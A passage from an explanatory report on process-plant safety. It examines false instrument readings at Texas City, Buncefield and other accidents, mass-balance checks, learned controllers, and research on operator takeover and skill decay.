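The company has also limited flow through the naphtha valve to about 10,000 barrels a day, slightly more than the closed drain can carry. It has a new stop-work procedure, written with input from the United Steelworkers union, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 44* (2025).

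The company took longer to revise its procedures for abnormal situations. Coyle (2024) reported in *CSB Updates Status of Seven Accident Investigation Recommendation* that by December 2024 they still didn't cover an unplanned change of crude, the step that had set off the final upset. The company was working on it, and the Board closed its recommendation on these procedures in May 2025 (Messer, 2025, *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 43*).

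The Board also asked ISA to add targets to ISA-18.2 for how long a single alarm flood lasts and how fast alarms arrive at its peak. That request was apparently still open when the Board voted on ISA's response in May 2025, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Board Action Report Notation Item 2025 41* (2025).

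## What if the instruments are wrong?

Having fewer alarms helps operators only if the readings that trigger the alarms are correct. At Toledo, one of the level meters the board operators relied on was set up for the wrong liquid. BP had made a similar mistake at its Texas City refinery before the explosion there on 23 March 2005. An automatic controller that uses the same sensors as the operators' screens can go wrong for the same reason.

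### A tower that seemed to be emptying

The explosion followed the start-up of a 52-metre distillation tower, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB)'s *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007). The tower's level meter covered only a 1.5-metre stretch near the bottom, ending about 2.7 metres up. During the night, an operator filled the tower until the meter read 99%, but the liquid had actually reached 4 metres. The written procedure called for 50%, but operators usually went higher because running out of liquid at the bottom could damage the furnace.

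When the day shift resumed the start-up at 9:51 a.m., the board operator kept the outlet valve closed. He believed he had been told not to send the tower's heavy product to storage, but the lead operator thought the instruction was about the light product. For three hours, liquid flowed into the tower and little or none flowed out.

| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level, as the CSB later calculated it |
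|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% (2.6 m) | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% (2.6 m) | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% (2.4 m) | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% (2.4 m) | 48 m |

The board operator began opening the outlet at 12:42, and liquid started to leave at 12:59. But the contents were heating up and expanding, and at 1:14 they overflowed into the vapour pipe. The relief valves opened and sent liquid to a drum with an open stack. The drum filled, and liquid erupted from the stack. The vapour ignited at 1:20, probably at an idling truck. The 15 people killed were all contract workers in or near trailers beside the unit, and none of them was needed for the start-up. Another 180 people were injured, 66 of them seriously.

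The board operator had six years' experience at the console and had done four start-ups in the previous five years. He expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and the screen showed it falling. One high-level alarm had been on since the night shift, which was normal for a start-up. A separate switch should have set off a second alarm at 78%, but its parts were worn and misaligned. He took the lack of a second alarm as confirmation that the level had dropped. When the pressure jumped at 1:14, he noted that the drum's alarm, which had a hole in its float, hadn't sounded either.

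An alarm's silence is good evidence that nothing is wrong only if the alarm is reliable. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a tower is too full. If the alarm detects an overfull tower 95% of the time and never sounds falsely, its silence reduces that chance to about 1%. If it detects an overfull tower only half the time, the chance is still 11%. At the refinery, staff had reported the tower's alarm switch as faulty several times in two years, and the refinery had closed work orders without fixing it.

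The operator also had too much to do. He was running three units, which BP estimated took 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in steady conditions, and the start-up added to that work. BP's reviews had recommended a second board operator for start-ups. The only supervisor on shift who knew the unit left at 10:47 for a family emergency, and nobody with that knowledge replaced him.

The board operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row and was sleeping five to six hours a night. The CSB estimated that he had lost 1.5 hours of sleep a night, or 43.5 hours in total, and concluded that fatigue probably contributed. The crew kept trying to bring the pressure down without asking why it was rising, which fits that conclusion. A rested operator with a colleague beside him would have been more likely to question the incorrect level reading.

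### Why the reading fell

The level meter measured how much the liquid buoyed up a solid body hanging in it. Once the liquid covered that body, adding more made no difference, and the reading depended only on the liquid's density. The CSB's test results fit a simple rule:

reading when covered = 100% × relative density / 0.705

Relative density is a liquid's density compared with that of water. When cool, the liquid had a relative density of 0.67, which gives a reading of 95%. At about 150°C, the temperature at the bottom of the tower when it overflowed, the relative density was 0.55, which gives 78%, the reading at 1:04. So the level on the screen was falling because the tower was heating up. BP hadn't updated the meter's data sheet since 1975, when the tower was part of a different process.

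At Toledo, the level meter had been calibrated for a relative density of 0.998, almost the same as water, but was measuring naphtha at about 0.72. Meters that work by pressure or buoyancy would then show

0.72 / 0.998 = 72% of the true height

so a drum 90% full would read 65%. The reading could even fall while the drum stayed full, if naphtha replaced heavier liquid as it drained away. This may be why a board operator thought the level was dropping when the drum was still overfull.

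### Finding the missing liquid

The Texas City operators could have discovered the false level from the flows. This calculation is called a mass balance, because whatever goes into a vessel and doesn't come out must still be there. With volumes instead of masses, it is

level now = starting level + (inflow − outflow) × time / floor area

The board operator's screens gave a starting level of 2.7 metres, an inflow of 20,000 barrels a day (132 cubic metres an hour) and an outflow of about 4,100 barrels a day (27 cubic metres an hour). The tower's floor area was 11.4 square metres. If those flows stayed constant from 9:51 to 11:16, the level should have been

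2.7 + (132 − 27) × 1.42 / 11.4 = about 16 metres

while the meter showed 2.6. Two of the inputs were wrong: the starting level was really 4 metres, and the outflow was zero or close to it. With those corrections, the answer is about 20 metres, the same as the CSB's figure. The CSB also used mass balances, so the match isn't independent proof, but it shows how little information the check needs. Even with the two false inputs, the calculated level would have risen 1.5 metres, the meter's entire range, in the first ten minutes.

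At first, the missing liquid could plausibly have gone elsewhere. Operators were used to the level dropping as liquid filled the pipes and heat exchangers, and the day operator didn't know that the night shift had already filled them. But by 11:16, about 150 cubic metres had apparently disappeared, and the amount was growing every minute.

The control system showed inflow and outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the balance. The procedure didn't require the calculation, and the training didn't cover why it mattered. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had recommended displays with mass-balance summaries in 1997, after an explosion at another refinery.

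A mass balance is limited as an alarm because meter errors accumulate. If one flow meter reads 2% too high, an error of 400 barrels a day, the calculated level in this tower drifts by 0.23 metres an hour, or more than five metres in a day. Engineers could instead compare the calculated and measured changes over the past hour and set the alarm at a difference of one metre, about a ninth of the error at Texas City.

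The check also can't show which reading is false. A computer that relies on the wrong meter and replaces the other reading with a calculated value can hide a real rise in level, as in the example of Honeywell's agent. A safer first response is a warning that the readings disagree.

### A shut valve and a stuck gauge

The explosion that prompted HSE's recommendation happened at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes a control valve that was shut when the control system indicated it was open. In general, this can happen if a screen shows the position the computer requested instead of the valve's actual position. An operator who presses "open" again gets the same false confirmation. A flow meter beyond the valve, or a rising level in front of it, can reveal the problem, but the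 displays at Milford Haven gave no overview of the process. According to the CSB, the operators there didn't know how to calculate a mass balance.

At 3:05 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the level gauge stuck on a tank that was filling with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, leaving the operators without a correct reading. According to the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the regulators' account of the accident, three alarms relied on this gauge, so none of them could sound. An independent switch should have stopped the filling, but it didn't work because the installers hadn't fitted a padlock that held its test lever in place. They seem to have thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering.

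Petrol was spilling from the tank by 5:37 a.m., and the vapour exploded just after 6, injuring more than 40 people. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising the gauge to its highest position and letting it settle, and they didn't always record the fault.

The supervisors couldn't see the flow rate in the pipeline filling the tank, so they didn't know that it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. Even at the lower rate, the tank would have received 275 cubic metres in the first half hour after the gauge stuck, nearly 5% of its capacity. With the inflow on the screen, they could have spotted the stuck gauge about two hours before the overflow. They would also have needed the outflow, because a level can stay flat if road tankers are taking fuel out as fast as it arrives.

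Later versions of the gauging system could sound an alarm when the level and the filling data disagreed. The Competent Authority also found that the screen had a red emergency stop button that had never been connected. Several supervisors didn't know this, so they were wrong about how they could intervene as well as about the level.

### Would automatic control have done better?

A false reading doesn't always lead an automatic controller to the wrong action. The procedure at Texas City called for the outlet valve to run in automatic with a set point of 50%. Every reading in the table is above 50%, so an ordinary PID loop would have kept the valve open and probably prevented the overflow. With a set point of 90%, closer to the way the operators ran the tower, the loop would have started closing the valve before 11:50, while the tower was still filling.

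A learned controller trained on the tower's own records could have picked up the operators' habit of overfilling it. In 15 of the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and the accident, the liquid rose beyond the meter's range. The 18 earlier start-ups didn't end in an explosion, so the records would have made a very full tower look acceptable. The controller also couldn't have learned from them whether the tower was filled to 3 metres or 30, because this type of meter can't read above 100%. Training in a simulator would avoid that problem, but only if the engineers simulated the meter's faults as well as the tower.

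A stuck gauge can also put a controller in a state that never occurred in its training. Yokogawa trained a controller to hold the lowest tank of a three-tank rig at 30%. If that tank's gauge stuck at 25%, the controller might keep adding water, and soon the valve could be fully open and the upper tanks high, with the lowest still reading 25%. Each of these readings is possible alone, so limits on individual sensors wouldn't catch the fault. But the combination couldn't last with working gauges, so the controller would have learned nothing useful about it in training.

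The controller would still choose an action. In a simple version of the kernel method, it takes a weighted average of what worked in the training states, with

weight = exp(−distance² / 2)

where the distance measures how different each training state is from the present one. Suppose the nearest training state is 5 units away and favours opening the valve, and the only other one is 6 units away and favours closing it. Their weights are 0.0000037 and 0.000000015, so neither resembles the present state. But an average depends only on their relative sizes, which gives the nearer state 99.6% of the total. The controller would open the valve almost as decisively as if it had been trained on exactly this situation.

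In this version, engineers could detect the problem by checking the weights before averaging them. A familiar state has at least one weight near 1. If all the weights are tiny, the program can warn the operator and stop using the learned rule. Neural networks have no built-in measure this simple. A common substitute is to train several networks and check whether their outputs differ, but networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

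### Teaching a controller to doubt its sensors

Engineers could give a learned controller both the measured level and the gap between that level and the one calculated from a mass balance. They would also need to put false readings into the simulator and reward the controller for responding safely. Otherwise the gap would always be close to zero in training, and the controller would not learn to use it.

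Another approach is to train a separate model to predict each reading from the others and flag large differences. This is useful where no simple equation links the readings, as with product purity. For a level reading, the written equation is the better check because it holds even in conditions the plant has never recorded. A learned prediction may fail in the same unfamiliar conditions as the controller.

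More sensors allow more of these checks but also mean more faults. The AI system on ENEOS's butadiene unit at Kawasaki uses 363 sensors. If each gave a false reading once in ten years, a hypothetical but plausible rate, the system would receive one about every ten days and would have to keep working despite most of them.

Companies running learned controllers have published little about how they cope with false readings. At least one sensor on the Yokkaichi column has probably given a false reading in four years, but ENEOS Materials' account doesn't describe how the controller responded. Honeywell's sensor malfunction agent is meant to find the kinds of fault seen at Buncefield and Texas City, but the preview of it didn't test how many it finds.

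Engineers could run a fairly simple simulator test in which they freeze one reading, make another drift and show a closed valve as open, first separately and then together. They could measure how far the real level moved before the controller or the operator responded, and count the false warnings during normal running. Testing the faults together matters because at Texas City the level and outflow readings were both wrong and two alarms failed.

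The engineers would also have to decide what the controller should do once it detects a fault. Holding every valve where it is would have kept the tower filling at Texas City, though it may seem cautious. In the last seconds before the explosion, the operators shut off the furnace's fuel, but the feed was still running.

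## Can someone who mostly watches take over?

When an automatic controller can no longer cope, a board operator may have to take over a process they haven't adjusted by hand for weeks. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation makes this job harder and people worse at it. Bainbridge was writing about process plants long before learned controllers, and the main experiments since then have also used conventional automation. Together, these experiments suggest that trained people can often take over if the failure is obvious and they have plenty of time. The results are less encouraging when the failure is hidden or time is short.

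### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave people the tasks nobody knew how to automate. In a plant, these often involve handling abnormal situations. To take over in one, an operator needs the manual skill to steady the process and enough understanding to work out what has gone wrong. Both come from practice, and automation removes most of that practice. The process is also likely to be in an unusual state, so the operator needs more skill than on an ordinary day.

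In the meantime the operator's main task is monitoring, which people do badly when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asking the operator to check the computer's work. If the computer uses more measurements than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can judge only whether they look acceptable. The difficulty presumably lasts longer with a learned controller, because engineers may be unable to trace the reason for a move even afterwards.

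An operator who takes over also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, including the current readings, what the process will probably do next and what the operator will have to do about it. Someone controlling a unit by hand has already worked this out. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to build up this picture, but an operator who has to act quickly must do so without it.

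Only some of these steps rest on observation. Earlier studies had found that experienced process operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners made it swing around the target. Skill therefore improves control, but an operator who just watches will return to a beginner's level only if unused skills fade fast enough. The early arrivals were observed as a working habit, but they don't show how much of the picture an operator could form in five minutes.

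Bainbridge relied on experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Bainbridge concluded that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and that alarms have to do it. That is a bit too strong for a control room, where operators look at many displays and adjust other units, and may still notice something when their attention has slipped. Relying on alarms also means that someone has to notice when an alarm fails. At Texas City, the board operator took a broken alarm's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong.

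The claim about leftover tasks is based on reasoning about how designers behave, and it doesn't fit every case. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller took over a job that was too hard for conventional automation. But an operator who has to switch the controller off must take over that job again.

Automation also frees attention that an operator can use to follow the process, so none of this proves that more automation makes takeovers worse overall. We need experiments to find out which effect is larger.

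### Experiments with failing automation

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied people doing a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions. When the expert system failed, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was probably low because people had gone from actively working something out to passively receiving the answer.

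In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people did a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. Automation that carried out actions helped most while everything worked, but people recovered worse after it failed. Automation that chose the actions lowered people's workload and raised their situation awareness. On this evidence, operators may recover better from a failure if they still enter the settings by hand, even if a computer chooses them.

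Attention is part of the explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that complacency, or checking an automatic system too little, occurs when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Complacency can be a reasonable way to divide attention rather than a fault of character. An operator who checks a controller every ten minutes makes 72 checks in a 12-hour shift. If the controller goes wrong twice a year, nearly all of those checks find nothing, while a neglected manual task soon causes visible trouble, and telling operators to be more vigilant doesn't change either fact.

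Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a general version of the trade-off, in which more automation improves performance when it works and harms performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked each system by its degree of automation. The degree rises when a system does more of a task or moves from gathering information to choosing and carrying out actions.

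| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The rank correlation is +1 if every increase in automation improves takeover performance and −1 if every increase worsens it, regardless of the size of the change. If takeover took 10, 11 and 12 seconds at three degrees of automation in one experiment, and 10, 60 and 300 seconds in another, both would score −1 as long as the differences were statistically significant. The −0.34 is evidence that automation tends to make takeovers worse, but plant managers can't use it to decide how many minutes to allow. Also, the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students.

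The harm seemed greatest when a system went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90. Only two of the six seem to have measured that performance, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks.

If the line is in the right place, a tool that warns of a pressure dip is less risky than one that tells the operator which valve to move. Advisory mode would then be on the riskier side, because the controller chooses the setting even though a person types it in. That doesn't fit well with the 30-person experiment, in which automating the choice raised awareness and carrying out the action by hand helped recovery. The evidence is too weak to assume that six months of advisory mode keeps operators ready to take over.

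### The nuclear simulators

The most serious challenge to the trade-off comes from professional operators. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested eight licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control-room simulator. The crews worked through procedures with a computer system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In each run a pressure relief valve stuck open. The automated procedure couldn't continue, so the crew had to find another way to close off the flow. With more automation, the crews handled the fault no worse, and their measured situation awareness went up.

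Their earlier results were similar. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe an experiment at a French simulator in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but did not affect performance during failures, awareness or workload. It was a weak test, since the participants were mostly engineers working alone and the statistics imply there were only six. In a 2009 experiment, automation took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators helped when something failed. The researchers looked for moments when operators had lost track, picked out 17 probable cases and had experts examine them. They concluded that performance had not declined as expected.

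They also point to four experiments in the meta-analysis that had fairly realistic settings. Three of these measured situation awareness, and none found that it fell with more automation, although two had very few participants.

Wickens and colleagues made five objections to the 2020 study. One is that the relief valve failed, not the computer system that ran the procedures. This matters less than it might seem, because the stuck valve stopped the automated procedure and left the crew to deal with the problem, as an exception does at a container terminal. But the crews didn't face a computer that did the wrong thing without alerting them. Each crew also had a stuck valve in all four runs, so it was less of a surprise by the second run.

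The objection to the awareness measure is stronger. After each run, operators rated how important various readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The rise in awareness was also only borderline significant in the overall test (p = 0.05).

The operators' opinions gave much clearer results and supported the trade-off. With more automation, operators reported worse cooperation with the system and more trouble staying in the loop. The degree of automation explained about 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings and 20% in the ratings of staying in the loop. Operators can misjudge their own performance, but Wickens and colleagues are right that these answers deserved more weight.

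They also objected that eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference, and that the study didn't measure routine performance. The small number of crews is now a less serious problem, because a reanalysis with data from two more scenarios still found no effect on response time or task performance. Without a measure of routine performance, the study couldn't test the whole trade-off, but it could still test the part that matters most for a takeover.

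In another nuclear study, by contrast, Tao found that situation awareness fell with higher automation, although performance improved and workload decreased. The study compared emergency procedures on paper, in electronic form and in a more automated computer-based form.

So Jamieson and Skraaning have shown that the trade-off is a poor basis for predicting how a trained crew will do, though they haven't shown that it is false. They argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that design guidance relies too heavily on models based on levels of automation. Another study in their 2018 presentation supports this. When they tried to rank six realistic scenarios by level of automation, they could justify almost any order, depending on which automatic devices they counted and how.

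The results of the nuclear experiments are more relevant to a refinery than those of a navigation game, because the crews were trained and the simulator was realistic. They are less relevant to a learned controller, because it has no list of steps for the crew to read. An automated procedure follows steps that people wrote, so an operator who takes over can see where it stopped. A crew that copes well with an automated procedure might therefore still struggle with a learned controller. This is an inference, since the experiments didn't include learned controllers.

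### Seeing the scene through a camera

Remote operators have to understand a place they aren't in. Mutzenich (2022) studied this for people who would help automated road vehicles that get stuck, in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*. In one experiment, participants watched driving videos and answered questions about the scene. Adding a rear view to the front camera view made their situation awareness worse. In another experiment, participants responded faster and more accurately when they watched 360-degree videos in a headset instead of on a screen.

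Schwarz cites data suggesting that a driver who has been relying on a highly automated car may need about 15 seconds to take back control, and up to 40 seconds to steady it fully. A remote operator who hasn't been watching would probably need longer to understand the scene, because a driver in the car can look around.

These times don't carry over directly to cranes. A yard crane runs on a fixed track or lane, moves more slowly than a car on a motorway, and normally stops before it alerts an operator. An operator who needs another 30 seconds to understand the scene delays a truck but doesn't usually put anyone in danger. In the earlier example with 32 cranes, however, the extra time would create more work than three operators could do.

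The risk of acting on an incomplete picture does carry over. The operator must know whether the truck driver has stepped out of the cab, and a front camera alone may not show that. Mutzenich's rear-view result is therefore a reason to test camera layouts, not to remove cameras. In the same thesis's forklift study, which is closer to terminal work, being able to vary the video feeds seemed to be a strength of remote operation. A terminal could show operators a stopped crane, ask where the driver is and what is holding the load, and measure how long they take to answer correctly with each layout.

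### How much time does a takeover need?

In a process plant, the time needed to understand the problem can decide whether the takeover works. The operator needs

time needed = detection + diagnosis + decision + action

and this has to be less than the time between the first usable sign of trouble and the harm.

At Toledo, the absorber tower's high-level alarms sounded at 5:53 p.m., and the fire started 53 minutes later, at 6:46. The board operators closed the naphtha valve 71 minutes after the alarms, which was 18 minutes after the fire started. They spent most of that time working out which valve to close, so a faster valve would hardly have helped.

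Average times can make a takeover look safer than it is. In this invented example, a vessel overflows 15 minutes after the first sign of trouble.

| Step | Average time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 min | 2 min |
| Diagnosis | 6 min | 5 min |
| Decision | 2 min | 1 min |
| Action | 1 min | 0.5 min |

The average response takes 12 minutes, which leaves three to spare. If the steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is

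√(2² + 5² + 1² + 0.5²) = 5.5 minutes

and if the total roughly follows a bell curve, the operator is late 29% of the time. Making the action instantaneous reduces that to 23%. Halving both the average and the spread of the diagnosis time reduces it to 4%. In a real upset, fatigue or an alarm flood could slow every step at once, which would make late responses more common.

The operator may be able to gain time before making a diagnosis. Bainbridge suggested that people practise certain responses until they are almost automatic. Suppose cutting the feed takes one minute and delays the overflow from 15 minutes to 25. The operator in the example would then be late only about 1.5% of the time, even if diagnosis were no faster. But the response has to be safe whatever the cause. At Toledo, cutting the light crude seemed a sensible way to reduce naphtha, but it briefly produced more.

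Bainbridge said that the response must be automatic when a failure causes harm within seconds. If that isn't possible and the potential harm is unacceptable, she said, nobody should build the plant. The automation can also shut the plant down where doing so is simple and cheap.

An automatic controller can also mask a fault until operators have little time left to respond. Suppose an unmeasured leak into a vessel grows steadily, and the controller opens the outlet valve by one percentage point a minute to hold the level. The valve starts at 50%, so the level looks normal for 50 minutes. Once the valve is fully open, the level rises, setting off an alarm after five minutes and overflowing the vessel ten minutes later. An extra alarm when the valve passes 70% would give operators 45 minutes to prevent the overflow, instead of the ten they get from the level alarm.

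Bainbridge called this camouflage and recommended that automatic systems watch for unusual movements as well as bad readings. A learned controller that coordinates many valves could hide a fault better, because it might spread the correction across them so that none moves very far. Engineers would then need an alarm on the combined pattern of movements. This too is an inference, but they could test it in a simulator by adding a slow leak and recording when the first alarm sounds.

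### Do explanations help?

Diagnosis takes up half of the average response time in the overflow example, so explanations seem a promising way to shorten it. Displays that show an automatic system's goals and reasoning have improved people's awareness in some experiments, though many of those used simulated vehicles.

Bainbridge warned that operators who follow advice react more slowly than those who can work out the actions themselves. She also cites an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer aid, because they made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that AI aids meant to support a person's analysis often replace it. Their claim is not an experimental result, but it fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation that people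 lose awareness when they stop working things out for themselves.

When an operator takes over, the most useful explanation may be more about the plant than about the controller's reasoning. In the leak example, the display could show that the outlet valve has gone from 50% to 85% open in 35 minutes while the measured inflow hasn't changed, which would suggest either an unmeasured inflow or a faulty meter. It would also show that the valve could open only another 15 percentage points. Engineers could build this display without knowing why a neural network chose each move.

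An explanation that relies on a false reading can be clear but wrong. A fair test would therefore include some faults where the explanation is misleading, and measure how long operators take to recover from being misled.

### Keeping the operator involved

Adaptive automation changes how much the computer does according to how busy the operator is. *What to Automate* (2013) describes a system that leaves more of the work to people in routine periods and takes over more as demands on them increase. This is almost the reverse of the usual arrangement in a plant, where automation does the routine work and people take over in an upset. The adaptive system should give operators more practice and keep them up to date on the state of the plant.

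Operators are busiest when the process is abnormal, which is also when a learned controller is most likely to meet conditions that were rare or absent in its training. A plant could avoid some of this risk by having automation take over the units that are running normally, so the operator can concentrate on the abnormal one.

The experimental support is mixed. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people ran a simulated control task while also monitoring a gauge, with automation on for between 0% and 100% of the time. Changing that share affected how heavy the workload felt and how well people monitored the gauge, but had little effect on situation awareness or performance of the main task. Alternating between manual and automatic control may therefore give a busy operator some relief, but this experiment gives little reason to think it prepares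 them to take over.

Another option is to give operators an active monitoring task. The traditional one, keeping a log of readings, doesn't work very well because, as Bainbridge pointed out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Plants could also add artificial controller failures to keep operators alert, but the operators may then stop trusting the controller.

A better task would make operators think ahead. Once an hour, the board operator could predict how far open a valve will be in 30 minutes, then compare the prediction with what happened. A large difference could mean that the operator's understanding of the process is out of date or that the controller is compensating for something. If each prediction took two minutes, covering four units would take eight minutes an hour. Operators could spare that time on a quiet shift but not during an upset.

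Making predictions might counter the passive processing that Endsley and Kiris blamed for the loss of awareness, but a plant should test this before relying on it. In a long simulator session, half the operators could make predictions while the other half only watched, until the controller failed without warning. Only the first failure would be a fair test, because operators who have seen one will be watching for another.

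## How fast do unused operating skills fade?

An operator who takes over after months of supervising the automation needs several skills, which fade at different rates. Some may hardly fade at all, because supervising still exercises them.

| Skill | Example | Practice while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Manual dexterity | Landing a container with a joystick, or steadying a level with small valve moves | Frequent for a remote crane operator who handles exceptions, rare for a board operator whose controller runs in closed loop |
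| Memory for procedures | The order of steps in a start-up | Routine procedures only |
| Diagnosis | Telling a blocked outlet from a faulty gauge | Common faults only |
| Knowledge of how the plant behaves | Predicting how far a level will move after a cut in steam | Partial, because the controller corrects most movements |

Watching the plant may not be enough to keep up a board operator's knowledge of it. A good automatic controller holds the level steady in any weather, so the operator doesn't see how far it would have moved without correction.

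### Sixty years of forgetting experiments

*Factors that influence skill decay and retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined the results of earlier experiments. It measured skill loss as an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores. An effect size of −1 means that someone who was average at the end of training would now score lower than about 84% of the group did then.

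*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reprints their results and repeats the analysis for skills that involve physical movement, using studies from the same period. The number of results behind each average is in brackets.

| Time without practice | Arthur and colleagues | Tatel, accuracy of movement skills |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | +0.02 (3) | Included in the next row |
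| Up to 7 days | −1.01 (89) | −0.13 (91) |
| 8–14 days | −1.52 (13) | −0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | −0.93 (19) | −0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | −0.65 (33) | −0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | −1.39 (7) | −0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | −1.03 (11) | −1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | −1.27 (3) | −2.51 (7) |

The choice of task can affect how much skill people lose more than the length of the break does. In Arthur and colleagues' results, people seem to have lost more after ten days than after a year because different experiments tested different tasks.

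*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the published version of Tatel's work, adds newer studies and covers 457 reports. On average, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month, and people lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about 6.5 months. They lost half their gain in speed after about 13 months. An operator who still works quickly may therefore be making more mistakes than before.

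Individual results vary a lot around these averages. According to Tatel, the length of the break explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results. People forgot real-world tasks more slowly than laboratory tasks, and occasional chances to perform a task reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by about 0.06. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a meta-analysis of training relevant to workplaces, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the break.

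### Pilots who could still fly

Skills that rely on continuous hand movements fade slowly. A review by the research organisation MITRE (2021) describes a 1962 experiment in which people retained a complex tracking skill very well for over a year, with a decline after the 14th month. Their initial skill level mattered more than how they had trained.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) compared hand skills with reasoning in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator. All had learned to fly by hand from the basic instruments, but only two still practised, even occasionally, without the autopilot or the display that shows which way to steer.

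The pilots' manual skills had faded a little, but they could still fly arrivals without the autopilot. They left their course in 1 of 48 assignments and strayed from their altitude in 5, compared with 0 and 1 with the autopilot on.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. Seven misjudged the point at which a pilot who can't land must climb away, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

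The researchers also introduced instrument faults and switched off the automatic warnings. All 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter. Five didn't check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five left their assigned altitude. Pilots who sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings in their airline training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

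The experiment had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that navigated by hand, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosis. But an older study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues cite, tested pilots before and after four months without flying and found the same split between hand skills and reasoning.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Following the automation closely may preserve navigation skill, or attentive people may be better at both monitoring and navigating. If the results apply to a refinery, a board operator who has been supervising for a year could still move a valve smoothly but take too long to work out which valve to move.

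### A start-up after two weeks

The experiments closest to plant work used a simulated waste-water plant. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students, 80 in each of three experiments, to start it up. In one experiment, the 13 start-up steps always came in the same order. In another, the last steps depended on a temperature. In the third, the students had to control a tank level while carrying out the steps.

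In week 1, the students trained for two hours. In week 2, a quarter of them practised the start-up four times with the manual, and a quarter did it once from memory as a test. Another quarter rehearsed the steps without operating the plant, for example by putting them in order and finding errors in a list. The rest had no refresher. In week 3, everyone started the plant from memory.

| Refresher | Mistakes, fixed order | Mistakes, order depending on temperature | Mistakes, two tasks at once |
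|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

At the end of training, the groups had averaged between 11% and 27%. The effect on production was worse, because a few mistakes can ruin a start-up. In the fixed-order task, students without a refresher produced 337 litres of purified gas after training and 83 litres in week 3. When the order depended on the temperature, their output fell from 396 litres to 19. The practice group's output in that task also fell, from 378 litres to 106.

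Across the three experiments, practice led to fewer mistakes than the test, and the test was no better than rehearsal. But the practice group performed the start-up four times and the test group only once, so the extra repetitions may explain the difference. In Frank and Kluge's experiment, the practice and test sessions both took about 30 minutes and practice led to fewer mistakes, so the results don't seem to support their suggestion that a test may be the most worthwhile refresher because it takes less time.

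The students were also beginners who had done only a few start-ups. An operator who has started a unit dozens of times would presumably forget more slowly. Frank and Kluge warn against applying the results to breaks of months or years. Klostermann, Conein and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on high-risk industries and note that little is known about which refreshers work in highly automated settings.

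### Do people lose skill after using AI?

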